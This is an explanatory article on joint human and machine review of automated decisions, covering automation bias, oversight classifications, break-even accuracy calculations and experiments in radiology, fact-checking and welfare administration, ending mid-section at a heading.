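# Joint human and machine review of automated decisions, and its limits as human oversight

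## What does it mean for a person and a machine to review a decision together?

Joint review is any arrangement in which a person and a machine share the work of checking an automated decision. An automated decision is an outcome for a person or case that a computer system produces or recommends. Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such systems widely, and European Union law requires a person to take part in many of the decisions that affect people most. Some authors call joint review symbiotic, and much of the literature classes it as "human in the loop".

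A claimant has just applied for a benefit and asks for an advance on the first payment. A scoring system puts the probability of fraud at 80 per cent, marks the request for refusal and passes it to a caseworker, who can approve the refusal, change it or reject it. The caseworker is the *reviewer*. If she reads the file, phones the claimant about an odd address and would have paid if the answer had satisfied her, she has reviewed the decision even if she confirms it. If she confirms refusals without an examination that could have led to a different result, she is *rubber-stamping*. A common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes the opposite fault, in which decision-makers reject a system's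 suggestions on principle.

Suppose the system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The caseworker corrects 60 of the wrong ones, a *catch rate* of 60 per cent, and wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct ones, a *false-overturn rate* of 5 per cent. Her *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that she changes, is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5 per cent. The override rate is the only one of the three that can be calculated without knowing the right answers, but you can learn little from it alone about how well she reviews. A colleague who changed 105 recommendations at random would have the same override rate, but would on average correct only 10.5 wrong recommendations and change 94.5 correct ones.

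A machine is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that four in five of the requests it scores at 80 per cent turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration matters most under *deferral*, a rule by which the machine decides some cases and passes the others to a person, because the score often affects which cases are passed on. The office might also have the caseworker record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This is *judging first*, a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing. Or her managers might put a *seeded error*, an output they know is wrong, among the real cases to test whether she catches it.

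The claimant can also respond through *contestation*, a challenge to a decision by the person it affects, with reasons, that can change the result. If the case reaches a court or regulator, the argument may depend on whether there was *meaningful human involvement*, the legal standard that separates a decision made with a person from one made solely by a machine. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot meet this standard by fabricating a human role.

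Britain runs a system close to this example. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and refers high-risk ones to an employee. The employee reviews the available information and decides, but does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes control cases into the referrals, partly to guard against human bias. Unlike seeded errors, these cases have no right answer known beforehand.

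*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the same tool, counts a referral as correct when the caseworker refuses payment. The caseworker's decision is therefore both the safeguard against the model's errors and the measure of its accuracy. If the model wrongly flags a claimant and the caseworker wrongly refuses payment, the assessment still counts the referral as correct.

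### Verifying, contesting, and what review is for

Verifying means finding out whether an output is right. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems, writes the reviewer's task as a function:

ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z × F_M → {accept, reject}

Here X is the data of the case, Y_M the machine's output, Z the additional expertise that the person brings, and F_M the machine's workings. Often the reviewer cannot inspect those workings, and F_M drops out. The reviewer's value has to come from the terms other than Y_M, because a caseworker who looks only at the machine's score is applying a rule that a few more lines of software could apply.

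Contesting starts with the claimant, who knows things that are not in the file. For example, the wage record may show a job but not that it ended last month. She may also accept every recorded fact and object to the rule. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* treats contestation as the core remedy in the EU's data protection law and transparency as a means to it. The remedy needs a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision, as PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* points out. In the Universal Credit case, claimants appeal through the ordinary route, and DWP has no separate process for requests that the model referred.

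People want review for different reasons, not all of which call for the same arrangement. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, discusses human review both as quality control and as a way to uphold the dignity of the person affected. An audit of old files can serve the first purpose by catching errors, without giving anyone the hearing that the second requires. The same analysis found that few submissions considered whether existing appeal procedures, designed around human errors and biases, would suit algorithmic ones. This gap matters because a caseworker's mistake may affect only one file, while a faulty rule affects every file like it.

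The third purpose is to make someone answerable, so that a named person or office must give reasons for the decision and bear the consequences. This purpose is the easiest to fake. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) lists what an organisation has to settle before a reviewer's role is meaningful, including which options she has, what data she gets, whether she has enough time, and what liability she bears for her choice. A reviewer who bears liability without adequate options, data and time becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish named a "moral crumple zone", the person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) warns that this arrangement can protect the machine, since a faulty system stays in service while its operator takes the blame.

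### Licklider's symbiosis

The word "symbiotic" comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who borrowed it from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, while the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and to take part in decisions while events were still unfolding.

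In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider tried to log his own working hours. He estimated that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. He admitted that a log of one person's work was weak evidence, but it explains the division of labour he proposed. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines would do the routine work between decisions. People would also handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability he thought was often much too large to neglect.

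A scoring system in a benefits office reverses much of this arrangement. The machine makes the evaluation and the person checks it, whereas Licklider had given computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. His term for the reversed case was "humanly extended machines", meaning systems whose builders had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. He denied that these were symbiotic, so by his test a caseworker who confirms refusals all day is not in a symbiosis with the machine. He also thought the partnership would be temporary, because he expected machines eventually to outdo the brain in most functions, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

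Later writers kept Licklider's term "symbiosis" but applied it less strictly. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the idea of the computer as a teammate to his paper. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) is closer to his usage. It reserves the idea for "centaurs", pairings that incorporate human intuition and learn symbiotically, and distinguishes them from human-in-the-loop designs, in some of which the person only labels data on request. Chiodo and colleagues apply the term to review, and describe a person who is neither the machine's labourer nor a simple assistant.

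Review work is hard to divide neatly between a person and a machine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns of the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that their different strengths will combine automatically. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The strengths often fail to combine; according to *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), few studies have found that the pair outperforms the better of its two members.

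### Who sees what, and who has the last word

Six arrangements cover most of what organisations do or researchers propose.

| Arrangement | What happens, in order | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend and approve | The machine produces an output. The reviewer sees it with the file, then approves, changes or rejects it. | The reviewer |
| Judging first | The reviewer sees the file alone and records a judgement. She then sees the machine's output and may revise. | The reviewer |
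| Deferral | The machine decides the easy cases. The reviewer sees only the ones it passes on. | The machine on easy cases, the reviewer on the rest |
| Machine critique | One machine proposes an answer and a second criticises it. The reviewer reads both, then judges. | The reviewer |
| Sample audit | The machine decides every case. An auditor later examines some of them. | The machine in most cases; the auditor can change how it treats later ones |
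| Appeal | The affected person learns of the decision and gives reasons against it. A reviewer sees those reasons with the file and decides again. | The appeal reviewer, or a court above her |

Working systems mix these arrangements. Universal Credit combines deferral with appeal. DWP automatically approves requests that no fraud control marks as high risk, and an employee decides the ones the model refers. Hiding the score goes further than having the employee judge first, because she never sees the machine's output. She might still guess that a file reached her because something looked wrong, but the control cases make that guess less reliable.

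An automated system can defer to a person without calculating a probability, but it needs an explicit mechanism for doing so. An entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes a municipal system that checks wage data by fixed rules, then either offsets the income against a claimant's welfare benefit or instructs an employee to look at the case. One of the flawed assumptions EDPS lists is that systems will hand over unusual cases unprompted. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built the handover.

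The table also leaves out what happens to people while their cases await review. Lighthouse Reports describes how Amsterdam's model flagged welfare applications for further investigation. A flag was not a rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and a correct final decision does not undo those intrusions.

### In the loop and on the loop

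The phrase "in the loop" has several origins, which partly explains why people misunderstand each other when they use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify three. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, she authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, her responses help to train the model.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without her, and *on the loop* if outputs emerge by default and she can prevent or change them. If the refusal of a claim takes effect only once the caseworker confirms it, she is in the loop; if it goes out at midnight unless she vetoes it, she is on the loop. Her screen might look identical in both cases, but if she does nothing,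 the claimant waits in the first case and is refused in the second.

Someone on the loop can watch the system live, examine its records periodically or set limits in advance. Only live intervention can correct the current decision, while periodic review can at best improve later ones. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed periodically for three months. Each was to review at least five completed conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and the project used their collective feedback to update the model only once.

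Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper belongs on the loop, a view many lawyers will find odd. A caseworker who must click before the process can continue is part of that process, and so is badly placed to supervise the whole. This is partly a matter of definition, and they accept that one person may hold both roles. When someone must hold both, they recommend an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or a design that brings out disagreements between that person's judgement and independent benchmarks.

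They also distinguish a reviewer's causal position from the independence of her mind, which depends on whether she could have reached the same judgement without the system. A caseworker who works from the documents could have, but one who has used the system's risk categories for years may have come to perceive risk through them, even when she overrules the system.

### How much can the reviewer change?

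In May 2025, Chiodo and colleagues published a formal classification that sorts setups by the influence a person can have on the computation. They use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can compute. An *oracle machine* is a procedure that may pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their model, the procedure is the automated process and the oracle is the person. The classification depends on the number of *real queries*, which are questions whose possible answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes, not counting a halt of the whole process.

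In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries to the person. The input alone determines the result (a total function, in mathematical terms), and the person can only let it through or stop it. In *endpoint action*, the machine makes one real query and the answer becomes the output, which corresponds to a many-one reduction. In *involved interaction*, which corresponds to a Turing reduction, it makes more than one query, potentially with no limit fixed beforehand. For example, a route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her, starting with the choice of destination.

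For the benefit claim, the class depends on what happens when the caseworker clicks "reject" on the system's refusal. If the click only stops the refusal and leaves the claim in a queue, she is a trivial monitor. If it releases the money, her answer selects between two outcomes and the setup is endpoint action. For involved interaction, the system would have to ask her partway through whether something explains the gap between declared and recorded income, recalculate from her reply, and perhaps ask again.

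The classification does not match the distinction between the gate and the switch. For Baum and Laux, a caseworker whose compulsory signature can only release or halt a refusal is in the loop, because nothing takes effect without her. Chiodo and colleagues class the same signature as trivial monitoring, because she cannot alter what she signs. Their approach lets an inspector ask which different results a person's answers could produce, which is a better question than whether a person is present.

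The answer describes what is possible, which may differ greatly from what happens. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to choosing once from a list of 2²⁰ options, about a million, but only the questions are feasible for a person. A reviewer with real choices also may not use them. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA as such a case. In their reading, the lender's reviewer appeared to have endpoint action but looked only at the score, and so reverted to trivial monitoring.

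They favour involved interaction for consequential decisions because each question exposes a little of what the machine is doing. Their argument rests on the structure of the interaction, without measurements of reviewers at work, and they grant that long exchanges bring fatigue and let biases accumulate. They also note that involved interaction can make it harder to tell who is answerable for a decision. When the caseworker makes one choice at the end, her contribution is easy to identify. After thirty exchanges, each of which shaped the next, even a complete log of questions and replies may not show whether she or the machine produced the refusal.

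## When does a human reviewer make an automated decision more accurate?

A reviewer makes automated decisions more accurate if the wrong outputs she corrects outnumber the correct ones she spoils. With yes-or-no decisions this is easy to calculate, since changing a wrong answer always makes it right and changing a right answer always makes it wrong. Let e be the machine's error rate, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false-overturn rate. Per decision, she removes e·h errors on average and introduces (1 − e)·f. If every error costs the same, review helps only if

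e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of a machine's wrong outputs and overturns 2 per cent of its correct ones. Her effect on accuracy depends heavily on how often the machine is already right.

| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
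| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 206 |

The reviewer corrects as many errors as she introduces when the machine's error rate is about 4.8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the office pays for 10,000 reviews and gets ten fewer errors. At 1 per cent, she more than doubles the errors, and even if she caught all 100 of the machine's mistakes, she would still introduce 198 of her own. To avoid adding errors at that rate while catching 40 per cent of the machine's mistakes, she could overturn no more than about one correct decision in 250.

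Better machines therefore make review harder to justify on accuracy alone. As e falls, the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Another way to write the rule is h/f > (1 − e)/e. The catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-overturn rate when the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The benefits caseworker described earlier has a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false-overturn rate of 5 per cent, a ratio of 12. That is enough to cut her machine's errors from 100 to 85 per thousand decisions, but it would not be enough to improve on a machine with half the error rate.

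Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical may not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. Someone who lowers her threshold for raising an alarm in such a task usually catches more errors and raises more false alarms, so h and f rise together. She needs better cues to improve the ratio between them. The table also assumes that h stays at 40 per cent as errors become rare. This is probably generous, because human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. But a reviewer who learns that the machine is usually right may also overturn fewer correct outputs. An office applying the rule has to measure h and f at its own machine's error rate.

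Few organisations can tell whether their reviewers make decisions more accurate, because they seldom find out which outputs were correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system where nearly 400 radiologists used an AI tool to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In some cases the radiologist diagnosed a clot when the tool had predicted none. When these patients had follow-up scans within 30 days, radiologist and tool agreed in 54 per cent of the scans that there was no clot. This suggests that a fair number of the overrides were mistaken. But 54 per cent is not the rate of mistaken overrides, because some of those patients may have had a real clot that treatment cleared, and many patients never have a second scan.

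### When errors have different costs

Usually one kind of error is worse than the other. If L is the cost of an error that the reviewer corrects and K the cost of one that she introduces, review helps when

e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·K

In the 1 per cent row of the table, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 198, so review is worthwhile if the errors she corrects are at least about five times as bad as the ones she introduces. This could easily be true in a benefits office that sends her only the refusals, where she corrects wrongful refusals and introduces wrongful payments. The office may reasonably think that leaving a family without money is ten times worse than overpaying someone. If it sent her only the approvals, the same judgement would count against review. A sensible policy might therefore have a person review every refusal but none of the approvals.

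Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much of the reviewer's time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the reviewer, itself an AI model, checks figures in a draft. The test counts each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error, which is 27 minutes of lookups divided by the 600 minutes lost to a missed error. That threshold assumes the check always finds the error. If it found only 40 per cent of errors, the threshold would be 11.25 per cent. The model behaved roughly as these figures implied, checking almost everything or almost nothing and switching near the break-even point.

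### What a person can add, and how the gain disappears

A reviewer is most likely to catch a large share of a machine's errors when the reviewer has information the machine lacks. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the referral notes mention a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. A machine that receives only the image cannot make that distinction.

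A reviewer who reasoned perfectly would do at least as well with the machine's prediction as without it, because she would use it where it helped and ignore it elsewhere. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested how far real experts fall short of this. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether she also saw an algorithm's probabilities of disease and whether she saw the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. This gave four conditions, and most participants read X-rays from 15 patients in each. Smaller groups read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the algorithm's help, which let the researchers see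 how a radiologist's assessment of the same image changed.

No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard the algorithm, which used only the image, ranked patients by risk better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Seeing the algorithm's predictions shrank the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own by 18.3 per cent, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average deviation from the panel's verdict by 4.0 per cent. The panel had read the history too, which may make participants who had it look more accurate than they were, but the result fits the idea that people contribute most through information the machine lacks.

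The flat average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the prediction helped when the algorithm was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined evidence, expressed in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

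log-odds of disease = b × (evidence from the algorithm) + d × (evidence from her own reading)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence from the algorithm that adds to what she already knows. The model that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They gave the algorithm much too little weight, an error the researchers call automation neglect. On its own, this error would lose some of the algorithm's benefit but do no harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her assessment too little still adjusts it in the right direction.

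The harm comes from *signal dependence neglect*, which means treating the algorithm's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same image. Suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients and the algorithm puts the probability at 30 per cent. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence of disease. But a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow on the image, and thinks disease more likely than not, should perhaps take 30 per cent as a sign that the shadow is less worrying than she thought. If she counts the shadow twice, she raises her estimate when she should lower it. The researchers calculated that this mistake would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of the readings, and in those readings accuracy did fall when radiologists saw the prediction. The modelling was not preregistered, but the model with both errors reproduced the harm from middling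 predictions, and the models without signal dependence neglect did not.

So these experts lost the gain in accuracy without automatically approving any predictions. A reviewer can go wrong by giving too little weight to a good prediction and misjudging what new information it adds, as well as through automation bias, which is the usual worry.

If people combine evidence this badly, it may be better for radiologists to work "next to as opposed to with AI", as Agarwal and colleagues put it. They calculated, for each level of the algorithm's prediction, whether to leave the diagnosis to the algorithm, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10. For airspace opacity, the cloudy patch described above, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is very expensive,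 radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction.

The researchers used the radiologists' treatment recommendations in the same data to infer that the median radiologist regarded a false alarm as half as serious as a missed disease. For the reviewer with a 40 per cent catch rate and a 2 per cent false-overturn rate, this weighting lowers the break-even point from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent if she checks only the all-clears, and raises it to 9.1 per cent if she checks only the positive findings.

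### Deciding which cases to pass to a person

The break-even rule treats all the machine's outputs alike, but a machine that is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall may be wrong half the time on its hardest cases. Deferral sends people only those cases. The cutoff is hard to set because people work differently depending on what they see and which cases they get. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to find it from a single experiment.

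The method starts with a calibrated machine that gives the probability x that the correct answer is "yes". People decide cases after seeing x, and the researchers measure V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly at each value of x. If the machine decides instead, answering "yes" when x is above one half and "no" when it is below, it is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. Where V(x) is lower than max{x, 1 − x}, people do worse than they would by following the machine's answer, so the office should automate those cases and send the rest to people.

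The break-even rule also applies separately at each level of confidence. When x is above one half, the machine's "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − x. If a reviewer has catch rate h and false-overturn rate f at that x, her accuracy is x·(1 − f) + (1 − x)·h. This exceeds the machine's accuracy, x, exactly when (1 − x)·h > x·f. Her catch rate must therefore be higher than her false-overturn rate at x = 0.5, and more than 99 times as high at x = 0.99.

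The shape of the curve also determines how much the office should tell her. If V is convex (bends upwards), merging two different probabilities into one vaguer message can only lower accuracy, so the office should show her the exact figure. All of this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she receives, not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it. If so, V(x) is enough to predict the results of untried arrangements.

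The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. They could search the web and were shown a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o alone, without web access, would have scored 73.3 per cent. Measured by V(x), people did much better than GPT-4o when it was unsure, with 62 per cent correct at x = 0.5, and worse when it was confident. They were more accurate than the model when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. In September the researchers tried five policies on new participants.

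| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse signals, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
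| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was in the prediction for unaided people, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easy for them, which the assumption does not allow for. Including people under the best policy raised accuracy 1.6 points above full automation. Showing them the machine's probability on the cases passed to them raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. As in the radiology experiment, most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine.

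The two groups made different mistakes, though. The fact-checkers gave GPT-4o's probability roughly the right weight but overrated their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. That is a guess from two experiments, but it means that an office should measure V(x) with its own reviewers instead of using a curve measured with other people.

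The method leaves out arrangements where the person judges first and the machine then combines that judgement with its own. To estimate how much accuracy such arrangements might add, the researchers built a statistical classifier from both sets of probabilities. It scored 75.3 per cent, barely above the 74.9 per cent of their best policy.

Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could substitute a newer machine without repeating the experiment. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, and gave it web access. Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. The best policy would still pass 13.9 per cent of statements to people, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but this would improve on full automation by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements left to people lie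 close to the line, where it makes little difference whether a person or Sol decides.

The results look worse for an organisation that must have a person decide every case. With GPT-4o, people who saw the machine's probability would score slightly higher than the machine alone, at 74.1 per cent against 73.3 on the sample used for this comparison. With Sol, they would score 83.0 per cent, 3.4 points below the machine alone. The same arrangement goes from a small gain to a substantial loss because the machine got better.

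This calculation assumes that people would respond to a probability of 0.5 from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o, but no participant worked with Sol. The statements that are still difficult for Sol may well be harder for people too, in which case even the 0.4 points may be too high. Sol is also probably more accurate than its score indicates, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer key. The participants were members of the public checking trivia, and they had no source of evidence equivalent to a caseworker's telephone call to the claimant.

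Deferral also depends on how well the machine's confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct decisions, which the overall error rate does not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work, while the other needed review of 29.6 per cent. An office could learn little from the accuracy figures about how many reviewers each system would need.

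### Better than a person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people and machines working together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

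The result depended largely on whether people or the machine performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the machine when the machine was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same design and a machine that was 73 per cent accurate in each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and people and the machine together were 69 per cent accurate. In classifying images of birds, those figures were 81 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they pooled, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, as in most review processes.

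Most of those systems predate generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* on an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, all about generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The shortfall is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

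The update revises some details. In 2024 the researchers had found no significant benefit from having the machine explain itself, and had only three experiments in which people and machines did separate parts of a task. In the newer studies, gains over unaided people were larger when the machine explained itself, and results were better against both benchmarks when the work was divided. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. But the result on divided work agrees with both of Agarwal's experiments, which used a different method.

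The benchmark a study uses matters a great deal. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used an AI assistant made 47 to 62 per cent fewer errors on three of the legal requirements than unaided reviewers, and finished faster. This comparison does not show whether the reviewers were more accurate than the assistant alone.

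Human review can also make predictions worse when people and the model are equally accurate on average. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. For each set of profiles, participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust the estimate, and the option to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made the final predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

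These participants adjusted 63 per cent of the estimates, but they did not focus on the ones that most needed correcting. They changed 64 per cent of the estimates with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those with the largest, and when they did change a badly wrong estimate, they moved it less. This is unsurprising, since they had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model and nothing on the screen to show that it had missed by 30 percentiles. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs is in much the same position.

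### If accuracy is not the only purpose

Someone who accepts all of this might still want a person in the process, because review also upholds people's dignity and makes someone answerable. The participants in Zurich seem to have felt this way. They were asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova suggest that either people do not realise that review can reduce accuracy, or they are willing to accept the loss.

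Where law or ethics rules out full automation, joint review should be compared with an unaided person's decisions, and by that comparison it looks good. Both of Vaccaro's analyses found that machines improve human performance on average, and Agarwal's fact-checkers were 3.5 points more accurate when they could see GPT-4o's probability. An office in this position can set aside whether its staff improve on the machine and concentrate on how the machine can best help them.

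Where full automation is an option, the other purposes of review can justify some loss of accuracy, but the office should know how much accuracy it is losing. In the 1 per cent row of the table, review produces 158 extra wrong decisions in every 10,000, some of them affecting people whom the machine had treated correctly. A wrongful refusal does not obviously respect someone's dignity just because a person issued it. The case for review is stronger if that person has listened to the claimant or can be held accountable for the result, but neither requires her to approve every output in advance.

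Accuracy would often suffer less if the reviewer heard only the people who object. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people with a wrong decision contest it, along with 2 per cent of those with a correct one. Of the 10,000 decisions, 248 then reach the reviewer, and about 20 per cent of these are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all decisions. With the same catch rate and false-overturn rate as before, she corrects 20 errors and introduces 4, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 84. She would probably do better than that, because each claimant brings reasons and perhaps documents that the machine did not have. The example's weak point is its assumption that half of the people with a wrong decision contest it.

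## Why do reviewers approve wrong outputs?

A reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent approves 60 of every 100 wrong outputs. She could not have caught all of them, because sometimes no information available to her conflicts with the machine's output. The misses that need explaining are those where she had access to the evidence, such as a payslip already in the file. Their causes are hard to separate in a working office, because the same caseworker may be hurried, impressed by the system and worried about her job. Experiments can vary one of these factors at a time.

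### Missing alerts and bad advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a simulated aircraft. Half had help from a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the rest relied on the flight instruments alone. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The group without it did better overall. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), when the computer failed, the volunteers who had its help responded far less often than those who had only the instruments.

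A person using an automated aid can make two kinds of error. She makes an *error of omission* when she fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and an *error of commission* when she follows a wrong recommendation. For example, a caseworker makes an error of omission if she pays a fraudulent claim that the system failed to flag, and an error of commission if she refuses an honest claimant because the system recommended it.

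*Automation*, a report from the same research programme, compares performance on the same events with and without the aid. It concludes that the errors of omission arose from having the aid, so general inattention does not explain them. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, and removing it would have lost that benefit.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the best-known evidence on errors of commission, a 1992 experiment with pilots. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

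The outcome of a decision, such as a pilot shutting down an engine, does not show why the person made it. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak automation bias*, in which a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence, from *strong automation bias*, in which the person knows of contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as deference. As an example of the harm automation bias can cause, they cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which mistakenly fired on a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew. Its operators had followed the automated threat classification even though they had noticed that some displays were incorrect.

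The distinction between failing to consult contrary evidence and overruling it leaves out a reviewer who looks at the evidence without taking it in. A caseworker might open the payslip, glance at the total and close it. Her click log would show that she had consulted the evidence, and if asked, she would sincerely deny having overruled it.

Researchers also disagree about whether automation bias comes from saving mental effort or from misplaced trust. Skitka's group found some support for both explanations. In an early experiment, where all the information was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted it. In a later experiment the link was weak, and the group concluded that attention and effort matter far more when information is harder to obtain. If so, trust should explain most of the errors reviewers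 make when the evidence is easy to see, and effort should explain more of the errors they make when it is not.

### The authority of the label

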